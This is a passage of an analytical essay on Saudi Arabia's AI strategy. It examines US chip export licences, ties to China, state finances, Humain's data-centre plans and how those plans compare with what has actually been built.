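The United States hesitated more because of China than because of Saudi Arabia itself. DW's *US-China 'tech war'* (2023) reported that President Xi Jinping's visit to Riyadh in December 2022 produced 34 investment agreements, some in information technology. The best-documented case of Saudi ties to China involves a university.

In 2023, King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST), Saudi Arabia's leading research university, was waiting for a shipment of Nvidia chips. Data Center Dynamics, citing the Financial Times, put the order at 3,000 or more H100s at about $40,000 each, or some $120 million. Data Center Dynamics listed these separately from the chips for KAUST's new supercomputer, Shaheen III, but the two orders may overlap because they are similar in size and each of the supercomputer's Nvidia units contains a closely related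 processor.

That October, Kerr, Al-Atrush and Liu (2023) reported in *Saudi-China collaboration raises concerns about access to AI chips* that people inside KAUST feared its Chinese ties could keep it from getting the chips for its new supercomputer, and that several people had warned the university's leaders of this. KAUST professor Jinchao Xu had launched AceGPT, an Arabic language model, with two institutions in Shenzhen. Chinese nationals made up 20% of KAUST's students and 34% of its postdoctoral researchers. KAUST answered that AceGPT was one professor's project and had not run on its existing supercomputer. It said that only its own system administrator and staff of the American supplier, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, would have physical and system access to the new one.

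That report mentions no threat from a US official. The fear alone made people at KAUST want to limit their work with China. GZERO Media's *A Saudi tech institute chooses the US over China* reports that KAUST's next president, Edward Byrne, later indicated that he would cut Chinese ties if they put American chips at risk.

Saudi companies faced the same choice. In May 2024 Amit Midha, the chief executive of Alat, offered to divest from China if the United States asked. Alat wanted to make semiconductors, which would have been hard without American technology. Yet four months later SDAIA signed its training memorandum with Huawei, a company under heavy US restrictions. The memorandum did not involve advanced chips. Together, the offer and the memorandum suggest that the Saudis were ready to give up Chinese partners if Washington insisted, but saw no reason to do so before then.

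People who disagree about the chip sales often have different worries. Martin Chorzempa, a sceptic, told DW that China might gain more from sending people to work and learn in the Gulf than from obtaining the chips. He also saw a risk that Gulf companies, with plenty of capital and energy, would build models that compete with American ones. Sacks defended the sales at the forum by arguing that diversion was "not a risk with a friend like Saudi Arabia" (quoted by Maccioni and colleagues). He may well be right about smuggling, since large server racks are easy to count, but Chorzempa's concerns would remain even if no chips were diverted.

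Soliman made a better case for the sales in a January 2026 memo for the Middle East Institute. He argued that the United States needs more total compute than China and can get some of it by building in friendly countries, which would then depend on American technology. This works only if the Saudis keep Chinese technology and users out of the relevant data centres, so his argument also supports strict conditions on the sales.

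US policy towards China has become less strict. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain sales of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips to China. Long delays for a Saudi university's H100s are now harder to justify, though this argument does not extend to the newer Blackwell chips that Humain wants.

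### The licence of November 2025

If US approval was the constraint, chips should have arrived when Washington issued licences, and in the quantities it allowed. This is largely what happened. According to Just Security, chips "did not flow" after the forum. Six months later, on 19 November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to Washington, the US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, on condition that they met "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Humain received at least some Blackwell chips in December.

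The department did not publish the requirements. Al Majalla's *Buying a brain* reported that the United States had banned Chinese equipment from the data centres and would monitor how Humain used the chips. It also reported that the Saudis had submitted a detailed plan for deploying the chips but refused any arrangement that compromised their technological sovereignty. Its figure of nearly 18,000 chips is below the official ceiling and close to the first phase Nvidia announced in May, so it may cover a first shipment.

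Even 35,000 chips were few compared with Humain's plans. Earlier the same day, as Hancock (2026), in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, recalled, the company had said it would buy 600,000. The licence covered about 6% of that. Soliman's memo gives a rate of roughly 500,000 chips per gigawatt, from which one can estimate the capacity:

- 35,000 authorised chips ÷ 500,000 per gigawatt ≈ 70 megawatts
- 500 megawatts, the Nvidia plan of May 2025, × 500,000 per gigawatt ≈ 250,000 chips

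Just Security's estimate for the authorised chips is higher, at about 100 megawatts. By either estimate, the licence covered at most a fifth of the capacity in the Nvidia plan alone. Humain's October 2026 plan for about 27,000 chips may need further approval. If those chips are in addition to the first 18,000, the total would be about 45,000, well above the November ceiling.

The licence also seems to have been part of a wider bargain. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* announced that, on the same visit, the two governments had signed a memorandum of understanding on AI and the Saudis had raised their investment pledge from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. Just Security cites reports that the Commerce Department approved the sales only after pressing the UAE to fulfil its own investment promises. A similar exchange with Riyadh is therefore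 plausible, though none of this proves that the Saudis received the licence in return for their pledge.

### The UAE moves ahead

In November 2025 Saudi and Emirati AI companies received the same chip allowance. On 10 July 2026 the United States moved the UAE to a much more favourable export category, alongside traditional allies in Europe and Asia. The Emirati government and approved companies no longer need licences for advanced AI chips, but other buyers in the UAE must still apply. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, listed G42, Core42 and the local operations of Amazon, Apple and xAI among those exempted. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cited the country's support for US military operations against Iran and its commitment to match its domestic AI investment with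 investment in the United States as reasons for the change.

Saudi Arabia received no such upgrade, and in September 2026 its companies were still signing deals with both American and Chinese firms. Elizabeth Dent of the Washington Institute, a former Pentagon director for the Gulf, reviewed the announcements at that year's LEAP conference and found that most of Humain's deals were with American companies, including one with Together AI for a 250-megawatt data centre. Other Saudi companies chose Chinese partners. The telecoms operator Mobily agreed to build cloud infrastructure with BytePlus, and other announcements included agreements with Tencent Cloud and Lenovo, and an Arabic model based on a Chinese platform.

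Dent still concluded that Riyadh preferred American partners. She proposed a phased route to better chip access, like the UAE's, if the Saudis accepted monitoring of chip use, cybersecurity requirements and enforceable limits on Chinese access. Washington would negotiate this together with arms sales, nuclear cooperation and other parts of the relationship.

But her model is open to dispute. Dent describes the UAE's new status as a controlled upgrade for approved users, while Just Security argues that it gave up most US control, because the limits on remote Chinese use were conditions of the licences that G42 no longer needs. The published rule partly supports both views. It keeps the general restrictions on dangerous uses and users, and it requires two Emirati AI companies to become American companies by April 2027 or apply again for their status. But it contains no new limit on remote access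 to replace the old conditions. For Dent's conditions to work in Saudi Arabia, Washington would need to write them into the new arrangement rather than copy the Emirati one.

Access to American chips may get harder before it gets easier. In November 2026 the Commerce Department introduced a licence requirement, effective after 90 days, for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Inquisitr reported in *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026). The legal position of Saudi Arabia, which already needs licences, probably changes little, but the rule makes deals like Mobily's more awkward if they involve American chips. Hancock also reported that members of Congress wanted to add chip controls to the annual defence bill.

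### American chips before May 2025

One objection is that the Saudis evidently weren't waiting for Washington to withdraw the diffusion rule. Saudi projects with American chips were under way before it did, and the Groq cluster was running by early 2025. In February, a month after the Biden administration issued the rule and while its caps were still due to take effect in May, the Saudis announced their largest AI commitments up to that point.

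KAUST's supercomputer, which the university chose in 2022, is an even older project, but it supports the reply less well. insideHPC's *‘Shaheen III’* (2022) described 704 computing nodes with four Nvidia superchips each, or 2,816 superchips, and expected the whole system to be in operation in 2023. The part without Nvidia chips did start that year. KAUST's *Top-ranked Arab university unveils Middle East’s most powerful supercomputer* (2025) reported that the university took ownership of the Nvidia part only in October 2025, under US licence conditions, for use from early 2026. KAUST did not explain the delay, and some of it may have been unrelated to export controls, but the university still needed US consent despite ordering early.

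These projects show that the Saudis could start without a change in US policy, but they give little evidence of whether the Saudis could have grown to the size Humain wanted. KAUST's 2,800 chips are less than half a percent of 600,000, and Groq's chips are for inference only. Humain needed licences for large numbers of Nvidia's best chips, and the US government decided how many chips it got and when.

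Companies can sign a memorandum or announce a five-year plan without an export licence. If the export caps had stayed, Nvidia and Humain could still have announced much the same partnership in Riyadh, perhaps on a smaller scale. US chip policy therefore explains the slow deliveries after May 2025 better than it explains the deals announced at the forum.

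## The case that the promises exceeded the means

The sceptical view of the forum is that Saudi Arabia announced sums and capacities well beyond what the state had committed, could fund or could staff. An export licence is useful only to a buyer who can pay for the chips, power them and find people to run them, and on this view Saudi Arabia could not do so on the scale it announced.

### Deficits and cutbacks

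The government was already planning for years of deficits when Trump arrived. In September 2024 the Saudi Ministry of Finance (2024) forecast a deficit of 2.3% of GDP for 2025 and said it would keep borrowing to cover it. Argaam's *Saudi Arabia estimates 2025 revenues at SAR 1.18T, expenditure at SAR 1.28T* lists the ministry's deficit forecasts as SAR 118 billion for 2024, 101 billion for 2025, 130 billion for 2026 and 140 billion for 2027, a total of SAR 489 billion (about $130 billion). MEES (2024), an energy newsletter, noted that the annual deficit would peak at just 3% of GDP. Saudi Arabia could still borrow, but its big projects now had to compete for money.

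Saudi Arabia had already scaled back its plans for NEOM. Dezeen's *Saudi Arabia lowers predicted number of residents at The Line by 2030* cited Bloomberg reports that officials expected The Line, NEOM's planned 170-kilometre linear city, to house fewer than 300,000 people by 2030, down from at least a million. A source said that builders would finish only 2.4 kilometres by then. The PIF had not yet approved NEOM's budget for 2024. Bloomberg's story on Project Transcendence, which The Edge Malaysia (2024) carried, mentioned the cutbacks and the projected deficits alongside the new $100 billion. The cutbacks could also help the AI strategy, since money that the PIF no longer spends on NEOM is available for data centres.

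The deficit forecasts were far too low. Zawya reported that the ministry later raised its figure for the 2025 deficit from SAR 101 billion to 245 billion. Xinhua's *Saudi Arabia approves 2027 budget, projects narrower deficit* (2026) gives the same figure for 2026 and about SAR 191 billion for 2027. The three deficits now total SAR 681 billion, against 371 billion in the 2024 forecast. The 2027 deficit would be about 3.6% of GDP, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Saudi Arabia approves $371 billion budget for 2027*, but MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026) reports a 31% rise in financing costs. The finance minister, Mohammed Aljadaan, still considers the debt safe, and about 90% of it carries fixed interest rates.

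The forum's largest promise, $600 billion for the United States, looks least realistic when compared with the size of the Public Investment Fund (PIF). The fund has about $900 billion in total (Hancock, 2026, *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment*), which is less than the later pledge of almost $1 trillion. Other state bodies and private companies would have to contribute a great deal.

### Results against the 2020 targets

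SDAIA's targets are for 2030, so it has not missed any yet. The interim results come from the Saudi government and from international rankings. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia ranks 5th globally, first in Arab world in AI sector* (2025) gives the government's training figure. Argaam's *Saudi Arabia ranks 14th in Global AI Index, 1st in Arab world* covers the 2024 index of 83 countries by Tortoise Media, a British news company. SceneNow's *Saudi Arabia Ranks Third in Advanced AI Model Development* covers Stanford University's AI index.

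| Target for 2030 | Nearest result | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of the workforce with basic training | over 1 million Saudis trained | Saudi government |
| 15,000 specialists and 5,000 experts | 60th for talent | Global AI Index |
| SAR 75 billion of investment | SAR 56.2 billion in data centres and digital infrastructure | Saudi government |
| 300 start-ups | 7th for commercial ecosystem | Global AI Index |
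| Top 20 for publications | 8th for citations; 42nd for research | Stanford; Global AI Index |
| Top 10 in an open data index | SDAIA did not name the index | none |
| "High maturity" of legislation | SDAIA attached no measure | none |
| Top 15 in AI overall | 14th in 2024 | Global AI Index |

A million people is fifty times the number of specialists and experts SDAIA wanted, but the figure includes anyone who has had some training. Many of them probably came through Samai, a mass programme that aimed to train one million Saudis, so the figure is a better measure of basic AI literacy than of specialist skill. Employers' demand for specialists was growing quickly. Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia’s mission to become a global AI hub* cites a report that AI job postings rose by almost 54% a year between 2018 and 2022.

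The investment figure is three quarters of the target but probably overstates progress. It covers digital infrastructure in general, and at $14.98 billion it nearly matches the $14.9 billion of AI investments announced at LEAP in February 2025. If this is not a coincidence, the government is counting announcements rather than money spent. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology also lists individual pledges, including more than $2 billion from Microsoft for a data centre, $500 million from Salesforce and $1.5 billion attributed to Groq. The Groq money seems to be Saudi, so it would not count towards the target for foreign investment.

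The two rankings for publications are far apart. A few strong research groups may be earning Saudi Arabia many citations while the rest of its research stays weak. The country's rank for commercial ecosystem suggests that business activity is one of its strengths, but it does not show how many start-ups there are.

### First for strategy, 14th overall

The top-15 goal is the one that Saudi Arabia has clearly reached, at least for a year. SDAIA's president announced it at the strategy's launch, as Wamda (2020) reported. Saudi Arabia rose from 31st place to 14th in the 2024 index, six years ahead of schedule. That is still well below its first place for government strategy, and the other categories explain most of the difference:

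| Category | Saudi rank, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Government strategy | 1 |
| Commercial ecosystem | 7 |
| Development | 26 |
| Infrastructure | 29 |
| Operating environment | 41 |
| Research | 42 |
| Talent | 60 |

The index's strategy category rewards plans and public money, while most of its other categories measure what a country already has. Joe White, who co-wrote the index, attributed the jump mainly to the $40 billion that the Saudi government had said it would put into AI, far more than any other country. His co-author Serena Cesareo said in *Saudi Arabia maintains lead in AI government strategy* (Arab News, 2024) that it was "still unclear what they want to do with that money". If the $40 billion was the proposed Andreessen Horowitz fund, the index gave Saudi Arabia credit for money nobody had yet committed.

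Size matters too. EnterpriseAM reports that the country came 10th by total AI output but only 24th relative to its population and economy.

The launch statement for Humain that OMalia circulated mentioned only the first place, not the 14th place overall. A large announcement had thus helped to earn a rank, which the PIF then used to support its next large announcement. The fifth place that Saudi media reported in December 2025 was for a different measure, growth of the AI sector, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia ranks 5th worldwide in AI sector growth, leads Arab nations* (2025), and a country that starts low can do well on growth.

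### Capacity built and capacity announced

Saudi Arabia's data-centre capacity rose from 68 megawatts in 2021 to 467 megawatts in the first quarter of 2026, according to official figures that Hancock cites. These figures cover data centres of all kinds, so the capacity for AI is smaller. Soliman's count from before the forum implies roughly 320 megawatts in early 2025, which would mean that the country added about 150 megawatts in the following year.

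Some of Humain's systems also started running in 2026. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported at the end of August that AMD chips were live in Saudi Arabia and serving customers there and abroad. Humain announced at LEAP that week that its AI infrastructure was operational, as Dent of the Washington Institute noted. Combs (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* that Amazon's separate Saudi cloud region was ready to launch within the year.

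Saudi Arabia's targets for data center capacity have grown much faster than construction. In September 2026, Humain was aiming for 1.9 gigawatts by 2030 and over 6 by 2034. By November, its 2030 target was 3 gigawatts, according to Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026). In Silicon Valley, the communications minister presented a national plan for over 14 gigawatts, according to Arab News' *Kingdom seeks to attract AI companies with computing capacity, capital, market access* (2026).

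| Project or goal | Megawatts | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All Saudi data centres | 467 | running in early 2026 |
| Humain's AI Zone with Amazon | 50 | deal announced |
| Humain's new Nvidia systems | up to 84 | planned |
| Humain and Together AI | 250 | deal announced |
| Humain, AMD and Cisco | 1,000 | goal for 2030 |
| Humain in total | 3,000 | goal for 2030, raised from 1,900 |
| Humain in total | over 6,000 | goal for 2034 |
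| Saudi Arabia | over 14,000 | government plan |

The rows overlap, so they should not be added up. But the three projects with American partners and a specific size below a gigawatt total 384 megawatts, about an eighth of Humain's goal for 2030. Saudi Arabia as a whole added fewer than 100 megawatts a year on average between 2021 and early 2026. If Humain is starting from close to zero, it alone would need to add roughly 700 megawatts a year from now on to meet its goal.

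### Who pays

Until recently most of Humain's capital came from the state. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that the PIF had explicitly told its companies to "reduce their draw on the sovereign". Amin wants to list Humain's shares in Riyadh and New York by 2029 and has begun assembling a team to prepare. Davis said that date would be difficult because investors would be buying into a company in the middle of construction, with most of its spending still to come.

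Humain also wants outside investors to pay for data centers directly. Al-Eqtisadiah's *هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026), citing unnamed sources, describes a fund that would initially raise $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors. It would help finance 250 megawatts of capacity that Humain is building with Al Moammar Information Systems, a Saudi technology company, and possibly a gigawatt later.

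The money Humain has secured in recent months is Saudi and largely public. Aramco completed its purchase of a 49% stake and is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026. In November the state's National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend up to SAR 2.5 billion ($667 million), as Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported. This followed a January framework for up to $1.2 billion and 250 megawatts. The Saudi state's share of the funding has hardly changed, though the PIF's part of it may be falling.

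The loan also gives a rough idea of costs. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) splits it into SAR 1.1 billion for chips that use about 25 megawatts and SAR 1.4 billion for substations and grid connections that could serve up to a gigawatt. If the first part covered the full price of the chips, the calculation would be:

- $293 million ÷ 25 megawatts ≈ $11.7 million per megawatt
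- $11.7 million × 1,900 megawatts ≈ $22 billion
- $11.7 million × 3,000 megawatts ≈ $35 billion

Loans rarely cover the full price, so the chips alone would probably cost more than this. Alvarez & Marsal estimates that the whole country will need up to $42 billion by 2030, including $32 billion in debt, assuming that only about half of the announced capacity gets built. Aramco's cash and the November loan come to about $3.3 billion, or 8% of that total. Other companies will pay for part of the total, so Humain doesn't have to raise all of it. But DataVolt's $20 billion plan for the United States would require nearly half as much capital as the kingdom needs at home.

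### The Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran added a cost that nobody could have budgeted for at the time of the forum. In early March, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon moved customers' work to other regions and expected a "prolonged" recovery. Hancock describes these as the first military attacks to directly target and disrupt a big American technology company's data centres.

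Humain told Bloomberg around the start of September that its timetable was still on track. That is weak evidence, since the company was looking for investors and its first big deadline was four years away. Dent, whose account is more useful, found that the war had made it more expensive for companies to operate in the Gulf, because they were paying for insurance, cybersecurity and stronger physical protection, but had not driven them out. The danger has also moved closer to Humain's base in Riyadh. In November, during renewed fighting with Yemen's Houthis, the Saudi-led coalition reported an attack on a tower in the city's financial district.

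The war is a reason to expect delays and higher prices, but it doesn't show that the promises of May 2025 were unrealistic when the Saudis made them.

### The reply to the sceptics

Defenders of the Saudi plans can point first to the construction record, which few countries can match. Capacity grew almost sevenfold in about five years, and AMD's chips are serving paying customers. Saudi Arabia can also afford the plans. The $42 billion cost is less than 5% of the PIF's assets and about a ninth of one year's state spending, and the builders would spread it over several years.

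Saudi Arabia also has room to add data centres. Alvarez & Marsal counts 12 watts of data-centre capacity per person there, against around 50 in the UAE and the United States. To reach 50, the country would need about 1,950 megawatts in total, which is close to Humain's earlier goal for 2030. The consultancy expects demand from government agencies that must use the cloud, large cloud companies that prefer to lease, and AI companies looking for cheap power. It advises on financing such projects, so it has some interest in calling the market "a build-out waiting to be financed", but the gap is large.

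But a low figure per person could also mean that customers are scarce, and Humain seems to be guarding against that. Amin said its planned venture fund would invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres or employ people in the kingdom. Soliman called this "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". Customers funded by Humain are weaker evidence of demand than other customers.

The sceptics' case is weak where it treats outside capital as a sign of failure, because owners of infrastructure such as data centres commonly borrow against future rents to build it. Soliman also argues that foreign shareholders could help Humain get the kind of access to American chips that G42 has. The November loan fits the usual pattern of infrastructure borrowing, because it pays for grid connections well before Humain has the chips to use them.

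Another sevenfold increase by the end of 2030 would give Saudi Arabia about 3.2 gigawatts. Humain's current goal would take up nearly all of that, leaving little for Amazon, Microsoft and everyone else. Growing sevenfold from 467 megawatts is also much harder than from 68. The AI deals at the forum were more modest. Nvidia's 500 megawatts over five years would need only about a fifth of that growth, so the capacity Humain announced in May 2025 was far more achievable than the goals it has set since.
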